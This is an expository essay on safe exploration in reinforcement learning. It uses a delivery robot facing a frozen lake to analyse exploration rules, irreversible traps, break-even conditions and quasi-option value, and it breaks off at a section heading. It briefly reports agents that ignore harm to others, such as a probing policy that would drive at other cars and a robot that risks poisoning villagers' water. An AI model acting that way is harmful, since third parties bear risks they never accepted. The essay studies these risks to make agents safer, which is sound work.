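# Safe exploration and the cost of correcting estimates of hazardous actions

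## How learning agents correct their estimates, and why some corrections are dangerous

Safe exploration is the problem of how an agent that learns by trial and error can find out what its actions do without causing irreversible harm. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses the rewards that follow its actions to improve its behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists it among five practical research problems about accidents and describes it as arguably the most studied of the five. The problem is difficult because the agent corrects its estimate of an action by taking that action, and some actions do lasting damage the first time.

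### The robot and its estimates

A delivery robot repeatedly carries parcels from a depot to a village. It knows a road that earns a reward of 0.9 per trip. There is also a shortcut over a frozen lake, which the robot has never tried. If the ice can bear the robot's weight, every crossing earns 1. If not, the robot falls through the ice on the first crossing, earns nothing for that trip, and never delivers anything again.

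The standard model for a problem like this is a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore define it as a set of states, a set of actions, and two functions, one giving the reward for each action in each state and the other giving the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot has two relevant states (in service and under the ice) and two actions (road and shortcut). It knows everything about this process except where the shortcut leads. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "always take the road".

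The trips have no fixed end, so the rewards add up to infinity whether each one is 0.9 or 1, and the totals can't be used to compare policies. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy is then worth the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Kaelbling and colleagues note that γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick to keep the sum finite. With γ = 0.99, taking the road for ever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, crossing sound ice for ever is worth 100, and being under the ice is worth 0.

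The robot cannot look these totals up. What it has is a value estimate for each action, its current belief about how much reward the action will bring, now and later. After each trip, a typical learning rule moves the estimate Q of the action just taken part of the way towards what the trip brought:

Q ← Q + α(r + γV′ − Q)

Here r is the reward for the trip, V′ is the highest value estimate available in the state where the robot ends up, and α is a small number that sets how far each update moves the estimate. The estimates converge on the true values under a few conditions, one of which is that the agent updates every pairing of state and action infinitely often. It must therefore keep taking every action, including the shortcut.

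### Why an untried action keeps its estimate

Suppose the ice is in fact sound, and the robot starts with an estimate of 50 for the shortcut and 90 for the road. It takes the road and gets a new observation of the road but none of the ice, so it makes the same choice the next morning and never corrects the 50. If it had instead overestimated the road at 120, it would have taken the road, earned less than it expected, and lowered the estimate over some number of trips. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Learners who pursue what looks good and avoid what looks bad correct their overestimates but keep their underestimates. He proves that the bias persists even when a learner still samples the worse-looking option, but less often.

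Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, write it as λ\*T − R(T), where λ\* is the best achievable average reward per step and R(T) is the learner's expected total undiscounted reward over T steps. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward approaches the best possible, which is what people usually mean by saying that an algorithm learns. When the ice is sound, the robot that keeps to the road loses 0.1 per trip compared with crossing the ice. Its regret reaches 100 after a thousand trips and 1,000 after ten thousand, and keeps growing at the same rate.

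*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) characterises exactly when a greedy learner, which always takes the action that currently looks best, can get stuck like this. The paper deals mainly with bandits, problems with a single state in which the agent chooses among the same actions again and again. The learner can get stuck when there is a decoy, a false set of reward estimates in which the action that looks best is not really the best, but the estimate for that action is correct. For the robot, "the road earns 0.9 and the ice 0.5" is a decoy, because every road trip is consistent with it. If a decoy exists, the greedy learner has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of settling on it for ever, even after sampling every action once. If none exists, its regret grows only logarithmically. Most problems have decoys, and for several widely studied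 reward structures greedy learning fails on almost every instance.

Language models can behave the same way. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma2 models, now an old family, too often chose the best of the few actions they had tried. In one version of the task, the 27-billion-parameter model tried almost 90% of the actions when there were ten, but only 60% when there were twenty.

### Three ways onto the ice

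An agent can correct a stuck estimate by exploring, which means taking an action for the information it provides rather than because it looks best now. With any of the three standard exploration methods, the robot ends up going onto the lake.

The simplest method is the ε-greedy rule. The agent takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random among all actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the rule as a way to force a greedy learner to explore. It is the most basic case of forced exploration, in which the agent has to take each action now and then, whatever it believes about that action. With ε = 0.01 and two actions, the robot takes the shortcut on an average of one trip in 200. The probability that it has been on the ice at least once passes one half at the 139th trip and exceeds 99%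 by the thousandth.

Designers often let ε shrink with time, but this does not fully solve the problem. If ε is 1/t on trip t, the chances of crossing add up without limit, and the robot still crosses eventually with probability 1. If ε shrinks much faster, say as 1/t², there is a real chance that the robot never crosses, but also a real chance that it never corrects a wrong estimate, which defeats the purpose of exploring.

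A second method is optimism about the unknown. The agent assumes that any action it has not tried enough is excellent, and acts greedily on that assumption. R-MAX, a well-known example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition that the agent does not yet know well. The largest reward per trip here is 1, so the robot rates the shortcut above the road before it has made any trips, and it drives onto the lake on its first morning. Optimism works well when mistakes are recoverable, because strong negative evidence soon stops the agent from choosing a bad action, but on the lake the robot gets that evidence by falling through the ice.

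Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for a problem about clinical trials, is subtler. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, draws one possibility from it, and takes the action that would be best if that possibility were true. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the advantage with three actions. The agent has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. A greedy agent would take the first action more or less forever. An ε-greedy agent would spread its experiments evenly, wasting many on the second action, which is almost certainly inferior. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it explores the third action, whose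 success rate is still uncertain, and almost never the second.

Now suppose the robot believes there is a one in ten chance that the ice holds. On each trip it draws "the ice holds" with probability 0.1 and, if it does, sets out across the lake. Trips by road provide no information about the ice, so its belief stays the same, and the chance that it keeps off the lake for fifty trips is about half a percent. A more pessimistic robot lasts longer, but even at one in a thousand it will typically set out across the lake within the first thousand trips or so.

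None of the three rules makes the robot cross less often when it has more to lose. The ε-greedy robot crosses at the same rate over a lake as over a puddle. The optimistic robot assumes the loss won't happen. The Thompson-sampling robot considers how likely the ice is to hold, but not how much it would lose if the ice broke. Amodei and colleagues observe that rules like ε-greedy and R-MAX make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. They add that cleverer exploration could do more harm, because a bad plan followed coherently over many steps can be more insidious than a random action.

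### Ergodicity and traps

These methods nevertheless have a good reputation, which rests on the assumption that the environment is ergodic. In an ergodic environment, every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. A trap is a state in which the agent has lost value it can never recover, or an action that leads to such a state. If the robot moves to a town it can never leave but earns just as much from deliveries there, the town is not a trap, because the robot has lost nothing. The bottom of the lake is a trap because the robot cannot leave it and earns nothing there.

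The word "ergodic" also has stricter uses. Bartlett and Tewari call an MDP ergodic only if the agent gets from any state to any other under every policy, and "communicating" if some suitable policy is enough. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use "ergodic" for the looser condition, which matters for safety because it requires only that a way back exists.

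Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, apply the term to the rewards themselves. A reward process is ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over one agent's whole life. Their example is also a delivery robot. It earns 100 points per delivery, loses one per time step, and chooses between a safe route of 20 steps and a direct route of 10 steps through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys it. The direct route looks better per trip, at about 89 points against 80, but an average over single trips hardly reflects the permanent loss of the robot. A robot that always goes through the crowd can expect 99 deliveries in its life, or 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

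Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume ergodicity in some form. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) explicitly assumes that an agent can always recover from taking a wrong action once. It then defines the diameter D of an MDP as the largest expected number of steps, over all pairs of states, that the quickest policy needs to get from one to the other. A well-known regret bound, which Bartlett and Tewari quote and improve on, grows as D·S·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and T steps. D in effect measures how long it can take to recover from a mistake. If a robot falls into a lake and a crane can return it to service in fifty steps, D is at least fifty, and the bound still grows more slowly than T. If there is no crane, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

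Later work has loosened the assumption without removing it. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) assumes nothing about the policies that the agent tries while learning. It assumes only that there is an optimal policy under which the agent keeps returning to every state. This makes the result more general, but under that policy the agent must still keep returning to dangerous states, such as the bottom of the lake.

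The assumption can also hide in the definition of success. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all of learning theory takes errors to be recoverable, and they count among its disguises the practice of resetting the agent at intervals and the practice of judging it only from wherever it now stands. By the latter standard a robot under the ice is doing splendidly, since no policy could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, make the same observation about asymptotic optimality, the requirement that an agent's behaviour eventually become as good as possible from its current position. (They also prove, under an assumption about the environment, that an agent exploring enough to meet the strong form of this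 requirement everywhere ends up destroyed or incapacitated.)

The assumption that every mistake is recoverable is reasonable in a video game or a robot simulation, where a failed run can be restarted. Theorists often start from a simplified world and find that their results degrade only gradually outside it, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that this will happen here. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise often performs only slightly worse under another, whereas an algorithm that assumes every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically because it doesn't account for catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues argue that training only where errors are harmless doesn't solve the problem either, since a sufficiently general agent will encounter situations in deployment that it never encountered in the laboratory.

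Physical machines routinely violate the assumption. The standard example is Moldovan and Abbeel's robot helicopter, which learns to fly by trying its controls and cannot recover on its own after a crash. They contrast it with a novice human pilot, who spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, sets it straight back down, and for a while stays low enough to land safely if the power is cut. An ε-greedy learner does not take these precautions, and García and Fernández (2014) warn in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that it may crash constantly. They point out that a learner that explores at random and starts with no knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. A helicopter learning this way would have to crash to learn that crashing is bad, and it could not then recover on its own.

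### Two errors

The robot at the edge of the lake can therefore go wrong by never trying a good action or by trying a ruinous one even once.

If the ice is sound and the robot never crosses, it loses 0.1 on every trip. The loss is silent, because no road trip will ever reveal it, and over a long enough life it grows as large as one likes. But the shortcut stays open. If someone drills a hole and measures the ice next month, the robot can start crossing then, having lost only the difference up to that day. If the ice is thin and the robot crosses, it loses 0.9 on every trip from then on. It has found out that the ice is thin, and it has no further use for the knowledge. (A fleet is a different matter, since the other robots can learn from the wreck.)

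Regret grows in proportion to time in both cases, and only the slope differs, so a theory that only sorts learners by whether they eventually do well will treat the two errors as the same kind of failure. Kaelbling and colleagues give the familiar advice to explore more the longer the game lasts, because settling on the wrong action then loses more. That is sound where a failed test wastes a trip or two. On the lake, though, every extra trip in the robot's expected life adds nine times as much to the loss from going through the ice as it adds to the gain from finding a better route.

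## What a test is worth when the harm cannot be undone

The robot has to choose without knowing which kind of ice it faces. Suppose it gives thin ice a probability of p. Write s for what the road pays per trip and g for what the shortcut pays on sound ice, so that s = 0.9 and g = 1. A robot that keeps to the road collects s on every trip. A robot that tries the shortcut collects g on every trip with probability 1 − p, and nothing ever again with probability p. Trying it is better on average when

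(1 − p)g > s, or equivalently p < 1 − s/g.

The limit for the delivery robot is 0.1. With γ = 0.99, as before, the road is worth 90 in total. The crossing is worth 95 if p is 0.05 and 80 if p is 0.2.

An agent that chooses this way is Bayes-optimal, which means it maximises expected reward under its own prior beliefs. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains that such an agent picks actions partly for the reward they yield and partly for information it can use to gain more reward later.

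The robot stays on the road without any aversion to risk, because it maximizes its average payoff and crossing would lower that average at p = 0.2. How cautious it should be depends on how good the safe option is. If the road were washing out and paid only 0.2 per trip, the limit would rise to 0.8, and a crossing could be worth trying even if it looked more likely than not to fail. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) describes the same reversal in agents that face a permanent failure state. Such an agent may accept smaller gains to avoid ruin while conditions are good, but gambling may be its best choice when conditions are declining and the safe action only delays ruin.

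### The value of the answer and the price of getting it

Imagine that someone could tell the robot whether the ice is sound for free. If it is, the robot switches to the shortcut and gains g − s on every trip. If it isn't, the robot stays on the road and gains nothing, because it would have taken the road anyway. On average, the answer is worth (1 − p)(g − s) per trip.

*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013) presents an exploration method based on what decision theorists call the value of information. In this method, learning an action's true value brings a gain only if it changes the agent's choice. This happens when an action that looked inferior turns out to be the best, or when the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the one ranked second. The method weighs this gain against the expected loss from trying the action.

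It is an easy mistake to value a check by how much it would reduce the risk of the action the agent already has in mind. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers this score for software agents deciding whether to check a stored memory before relying on it. On average the reduction is exactly zero, because the possible increases and decreases in estimated risk cancel out, so a planner that used this score would never check anything. Likewise, a robot that will cross regardless of what it learns about the ice gains nothing from the information.

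Crossing gives the robot the same answer as being told, but the robot pays for a bad answer with all its future earnings on the road. The net worth of the crossing, compared with staying on the road, is

(1 − p)g − s = (1 − p)(g − s) − ps.

At p = 0.2, the answer is worth 0.08 per trip, but getting it loses 0.18 per trip. Discounted over the robot's life, these amounts come to 8 and 18, and their difference is the gap of 10 between the crossing and the road.

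The first term, (1 − p)(g − s), is also the expected loss per trip from leaving the estimate uncorrected. This loss shrinks as the action looks more dangerous. It also limits how much the robot should give up to get evidence about the ice without crossing it, such as by drilling a hole. At p = 0.2, that limit is 8 in total.

In the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing a huge benefit all the time. In the terms used here, g − s was enormous and 1 − p was tiny, and a failed test would have killed him.

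### Patience helps only if the harm wears off

Now make the lake shallow. A failed crossing costs the robot one bad trip, on which it earns −c because it has to pay for a tow and a new battery, and on the next trip it is back on the road earning s. The answer is worth as much as before, but the price has changed. The robot loses s + c once, and losing that once is equivalent to losing (1 − γ)(s + c) on every trip for ever. It should try the shortcut if

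(1 − p)(g − s) > p(1 − γ)(s + c).

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit on p is about 0.84, so the robot should drive onto the ice even if it estimates an 80% chance of getting wet.

This limit depends heavily on how far ahead the robot looks. The loss comes once and the gain comes on every later trip, so a robot that looks further ahead has more trips over which to recover the loss. In the deep lake, how far ahead it looks makes no difference. The loss of the road recurs on every future trip, just as the gain from the shortcut would, so looking further ahead increases both in the same proportion and γ drops out of the comparison. The limit would be 0.1 even for a robot that counted only its next trip.

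A slow repair falls in between. Suppose the robot earns nothing for the length of fifty trips before a crane gets it back to work. The limits on p are then as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Back on the next trip, after one at −1 | Back after fifty trips at 0 | Never back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Fifty trips is so far ahead for the least patient robot that the crane makes almost no difference to it. Whether a harm is "reversible" therefore depends partly on how long the repair takes compared with how far ahead the agent looks.

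Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove that the average loss of a Bayes-optimal agent approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient, whatever the truth turns out to be. The result holds for a broad class of priors in a broad family of problems that extends the bandit. Part of the proof compares the optimal agent with a simple one that samples every action many times and then settles on whichever did best. For a patient agent, the losses from sampling are small compared with the later payoffs, and the optimal agent can't do worse on average than the simple one. But the model assumes that the same actions remain available in every period, however badly the last one went. The theorem is therefore no reason for a robot to test a deep lake, which it could not enter many times.

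### When a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Even when every failure does little harm, an agent can be right to stop testing. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but that step may never come. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "never" and spreads the other 1/2 over the possible starting steps, including 1/4 on the first step. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 on every step has a value of 0.5.

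If the agent never tries the second action, it gets 0.5. If it tries it once at the start, it has a 0.25 chance of getting 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to the first action, which is then worth 0.45. The expected value of trying it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so never exploring is a mistake.

Suppose the agent then tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. One more try, at any later step, is worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent should take the sure reward and not try the second action again. If the second action starts giving reward at step 5,000, the agent will never find out, but stopping was still the right choice given what it knew.

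The formula for repairable harm leads to the same conclusion. With s = 0.5, g = 1, c = 0 and γ = 0.9, the limit on p is 0.91. The probability that a try fails is below this limit at the start, at 0.75, but rises above it after the failure at step 100, to at least 0.99.

If a failed try is fatal in this example, the limit drops to 0.5 and the agent should never try the second action. The chance that the action has already begun to yield a reward rises over time from 0.25 towards 0.5, but never reaches it.

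Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, discusses a theorem of this kind by Laurent Orseau, who named it the "good enough effect". If an agent considers every computable environment possible, then for any prior there is some environment in which Bayes-optimal behaviour ends up permanently short of the best achievable reward, by half of the whole range of rewards. At some point the agent stops exploring because it expects to gain too little from it, and it then doesn't notice if the world changes in a place where it no longer looks.

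Leike also describes a bandit in which the agent clearly should stop exploring. The agent knows that one action gives a reward of 0.995. It has a hundred untried actions, of which one gives 1 and the rest give 0. With γ = 0.99, it should ignore all hundred, which loses it 0.5 in reward over a hundred steps. Thompson sampling would try about fifty of them on average before finding the best action, and would lose about 50.

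Economists have studied the same behaviour in firms. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, consider a seller who sets a price, sees noisy sales, and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose average demand at price x is really 1 − x and each unit costs 0.1 to make, but the seller believes demand is 1.4 − 2x. Under that belief the best price is 0.40, and the seller sells 0.6 units on average at that price, as expected. The profit is 0.18, but a price of 0.55 would raise it to 0.2025. The false belief is a decoy in the sense of Slivkins and colleagues, because the sales it leads to never contradict it.

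Kaji and colleagues prove that, for every discount factor below one, an optimal forward-looking seller who starts out confident enough in a belief like this stays close to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Small price changes cost little but also reveal little, and the value of a further experiment soon becomes too small to justify it. Under their conditions, a rational seller adopts a strategy that it knows will never reveal the true demand, and only infinite patience would justify learning it completely. They point out that outside evidence, such as a competitor's prices, could change this conclusion.

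Fudenberg and He's theorem is consistent with this because it concerns how much the agent loses, which can shrink towards zero while the belief stays wrong. Both results depend on the agent discounting the future. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls it a myth that the Gittins index, a well-known optimal rule for bandits, always leads to incomplete learning. It can do so with discounting, but Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version learns completely.

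None of these agents faces a trap. Recoverable losses are enough to make it rational for them to stay ignorant about some actions. If an action could lead to a trap, staying ignorant about it is rational even when failure is much less likely.

### Harm to other people

So far the only loser has been the robot. Suppose that its battery leaks acid if it sinks, and that the village drinks from the lake. Let H be what the villagers lose per trip from then on, in the same units as the robot's reward. A failed crossing now brings −H on every trip instead of 0, and crossing is better overall only if

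(1 − p)g − pH > s, or p < (g − s)/(g + H).

With H = 9, the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A robot that counts only its own loss will cross at p = 0.05 because it gains an average of 0.05 per trip, even though the villagers lose an average of 0.45.

An agent trained on its own reward has no reason to take this into account. *Agent Probing Interaction Policies* (2019) studies agents that learn to probe other agents to find out what kind they are. The probing policy ignores everyone's welfare, including the probing agent's. In the experiments, the probing agent moved straight into the other agent's field of view to see what would happen, even though the other agent might be a predator. The paper warns that in traffic, such a policy would probably drive directly at another car to see whether it swerved.

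Companies have run this kind of test on real streets. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) observes that developers of self-driving cars collect data by driving on public roads, which puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk. It notes that one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The paper treats whether such risks are justified as an ethical dilemma in its own right.

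The strongest argument for these tests is that others also benefit from the result. Suppose again that nobody drinks from the lake, and that N robots work the same route and one of them tests the ice for all. If the ice holds, all N gain g − s. If it breaks, one robot is lost and the rest stay on the road. The limit on p becomes N(g − s)/(N(g − s) + s), which is 0.1 for a single robot, 0.5 for nine and about 0.92 for a hundred. With a hundred robots, the test can therefore be well worth the risk even when the ice will probably break.

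That calculation is fine for a robot with one owner, who takes both the gains and the losses. It is much less convincing when the gains and losses go to different people. A pedestrian near a test car bears part of the risk without being asked, even if she will never ride in the finished product. A test can raise the expected total even when she would have every right to refuse it.

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that place orders on a company's behalf. The usual remedies are liability, which makes the actor pay afterwards, and regulation, which restricts the action beforehand. Liability depends on tracing the harm to its cause, which is hard when a web page, a retrieval system, a model and a lax review process all contributed. It is also a poor fit for irreversible harm,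 because money may not restore what was lost and the actor may be unable to pay full damages. If the robot's owner can pay at most 1 per trip in damages, the owner's own limit is 0.1/(1 + 1) = 0.05, five times the 0.01 that would account for the villagers' loss of 9.

An agent may leave others' losses out of its break-even calculation only if no one else could lose anything, or if its reward or the rules it must obey already account for those losses. Otherwise, the calculation can be correct and still justify a hazardous action that no one should allow.

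### Where the probability comes from

The rule's weak point is that it takes p as given, although p is an estimate that may be wrong, and only crossing the ice would settle whether it holds. The rule can handle uncertainty about p itself. If the robot assigns equal probability to p being 0.02 or 0.3, its overall probability of failure is 0.16, and it should stay on the road.

When failures do little harm, an agent can check its own judgement. If it tries a hundred actions that it thought had a 5% chance of failing, and thirty of them fail, it learns that it has been too confident. A robot whose failures are fatal cannot build up such a record, because the first failure ends it. Trips by road can't correct p, so a robot that overestimates the danger of the lake may avoid it forever. If p is too low, the robot's first evidence of the error may be the failure that destroys it.

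Acting on the estimates also makes their errors worse, because the robot tends to act where it has underestimated the risk. Suppose it faces a hundred frozen lakes, each with a true failure probability of 0.15, and its estimates scatter around that figure. It should cross none of them, but it will cross those it estimates at below 0.1, and after five crossings it will more likely than not have fallen through the ice. A robot with well-founded beliefs would allow for this by moving its more extreme estimates towards the average, but to do that it needs to know roughly what the average is.

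When H is large, the limit on the failure probability is roughly (g − s)/H, so ten times the harm requires a probability ten times smaller. This makes testing harder as the stakes grow, because trials cannot establish very small probabilities of disaster. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent examines the risk estimates that physicists made from astrophysical data before two particle-collider experiments began. The feared disaster was the creation of a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could destroy the Earth. One team's main bound on the probability was 2 × 10⁻⁸, which still allows for 120 expected deaths because everyone on Earth is at stake. Another team's most conservative bound allows for 60,000. Kent calculates that, to be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year,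 even with no weight on future generations.

Any figure that small depends on an argument that may be wrong. If the robot assigns a 1% chance to its model of the ice being mistaken, and a 10% chance to falling through in that case, then p is at least 0.001, however small the number the model produces. Part of Kent's remedy is for people to agree on an acceptable risk well before the experiment, and for experts with no stake in the experiment to help debate whether it meets that standard.

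*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes a situation in which the agent has nothing to base p on. In each of T rounds, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier, for a reward of at most 1 but with the risk of unlimited damage. When it abstains, it learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing. That reward can change by at most L for each unit of distance from familiar inputs, and every input here is at distance T. The agent can't rule out that the reward for committing is always 1, or that it is always 1 − LT. It may forgo a total of T if it always abstains, and it may lose LT − 1 if it commits even once. Both losses grow linearly with T, so no algorithm can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than T.

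Liaw and Plaut's proof shows only that no strategy does well in both worlds, which doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the agent should always abstain. By the break-even rule, a single test is worth making if (1 − p)T > p(LT − 1), which for large T means p must be below roughly 1/(1 + L). That limit is one half if L = 1 and one tenth if L = 9. Always abstaining is right only if p is above the limit, and nothing the agent observes while abstaining helps determine whether it is.

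## Learning about an action without taking it

Liaw and Plaut's agent is stuck because it can find out what committing leads to only by committing. The delivery robot has had the same problem so far, but a real robot beside a lake could get evidence about the shortcut without taking it. It could drill a hole, wait for the village to measure the ice, or watch a fisherman walk out. Even the prospect of such evidence can change what the robot should do today.

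In economics, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses an irreversible development, such as clearing a forest, whose consequences are uncertain. It assumes that information about those consequences arrives with time, whether or not the development goes ahead. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this independent learning. Under dependent learning, only development produces the information.

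### Waiting for news

Suppose a landowner can clear a forest now or later, but cannot restore it once cleared. Clearing it now yields an immediate payoff of 1. In the second period, cleared land yields 4 with probability 0.7 or −6 with probability 0.3 (for example, because the trees were holding back floods), and standing forest yields 0. The average second-period payoff from cleared land is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0, so clearing now is worth 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 on average.

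If she waits and learns nothing, she will still clear the forest in the second period, because the average payoff is positive. She gets 1.0 on average and has missed the first period's payoff. If she waits and learns which case is true before she has to decide again, she clears the forest only in the good case and gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. She should therefore wait if she expects to learn this in time, and otherwise clear now.

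*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines quasi-option value as the value of postponing for someone who expects to learn, minus its value for someone who doesn't. In this example it is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, which equals the expected loss that the landowner avoids by leaving the forest alone in the bad case, 0.3 × 6. Quasi-option value is never negative, because she can ignore the news.

Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value as a correction for a decision-maker who plans with today's averages and ignores that she will know more later. A landowner who plans this way values clearing her forest at 2.0 and waiting at 1.0, so she clears it. A tax of 1.8 on clearing now would reduce that value to 0.2, so she would wait, which is the right choice if she will learn more later.

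The correction doesn't always favour waiting. If clearing yielded more than 1.8 in the first period, she should clear at once even if news were coming. She should also clear now if the news is unlikely to arrive in time. If it arrives in time with probability q, waiting is worth 1 + 1.8q, which exceeds the 2.0 from clearing now only if q is above 5/9. If she has to buy the news, such as by hiring a soil scientist, she should pay at most 0.8, the difference between the 2.8 from waiting for certain news and the 2.0 from clearing now.

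The 0.8 has two confusingly similar names, quasi-option value and option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a book on cost-benefit analysis, defines its term as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, which gives 0.8 here instead of 1.8. The option value that Dixit and Pindyck made familiar in investment theory is also 0.8. In Traeger's account of the difference, the 1.8 is what learning adds if she waits, and the 0.8 is what waiting adds if she will learn.

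The delivery robot can reason in the same way. Under the break-even rule, it should cross when the chance of thin ice is 5%, because crossing is worth 95 and the road 90. But suppose the village will measure the ice thirty trips from now. If the robot keeps to the road until then and takes the better route afterwards, it can expect about 97, so it should wait. The same holds for a measurement up to 63 trips away. If it is further away, waiting is worth less than 95 and the robot should cross. The break-even rule is therefore correct only for an agent that doesn't expect evidence from another source soon enough to make waiting worthwhile.

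Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where society can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but also can't reverse the warming that builds up while it waits for better science. Estimates of how much the prospect of learning matters in practice vary widely. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a small survey at Clear Lake, Iowa, however, the compensation people wanted for committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

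### When only acting reveals the truth

Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, objected that a landowner learns nothing by waiting if the information comes only from developing. Leaving the forest alone is then worth 1.0, not 2.8, and the argument for waiting fails. Freeman also disputed that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann attributed this objection to confusing quasi-option value with the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative. If clearing paid 3 in the first period, the quasi-option value would still be 1.8, but waiting would leave the landowner 1.2 worse off.

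Fisher and Hanemann granted the first objection, which they said was obvious without algebra, but replied that whether learning depends on development is an empirical question. To find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast to be worth extracting, a company probably has to drill. But people usually learn about the environmental costs from research that doesn't require development, such as testing the medicinal properties of local plants. Fisher and Hanemann therefore thought that independent learning was often the more relevant case.

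Their other reply was that, even under dependent learning, the right policy depends on how much development is needed to learn the truth. Freeman had assumed that any amount would be enough. Suppose the landowner can learn the truth by clearing a hundredth of the forest, which gains her 0.01 now. If the news is good, she clears the rest and gets the full 4. If it is bad, she loses 6 on only that hundredth. The total is 2.792, almost as much as if the news had come without any clearing. She should therefore clear the smallest patch that reveals the truth.

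If she can find out only by clearing the whole forest, she will have no choice left to make once she knows. The information is therefore worth nothing to her, and she should clear everything now for a value of 2.0.

Most real cases lie in between. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and that felling more reveals more. In their model, the probability of learning the truth rises in proportion to the share of land developed, and information can also arrive independently of development. Applied to the landowner, the model gives the following results.

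| How the truth comes out before the second decision | Best share to clear now | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | All | 2.00 |
| By itself, for certain | None | 2.80 |
| Through any clearing at all | The smallest possible | Just under 2.80 |
| Only through clearing everything | All | 2.00 |
| With a probability equal to the share cleared | 78% | 2.09 |
| By itself, with probability 0.5 | All | 2.00 |
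| With probability 0.5 plus half the share cleared | 56% | 2.18 |

Attanasi and Montesano define the testing value as what a decision-maker gains from being able to learn by developing, beyond what she may learn by waiting. It is 0.18 in the last two rows. The chance to test sometimes, but not always, encourages clearing. For example, if the news has a 60% chance of coming by itself and clearing doesn't affect that chance, the landowner should leave the whole forest standing. But if each 10% of the forest she clears adds four percentage points to that chance, she should clear 44% of the forest.

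At 50%, the effect reverses. If she can only wait for the news, waiting is worth 1.9 and she does better by clearing everything at once. If clearing also helps her find out, she clears only 56% of the forest in the first period and stops to see what she learns.

### How good a substitute has to be

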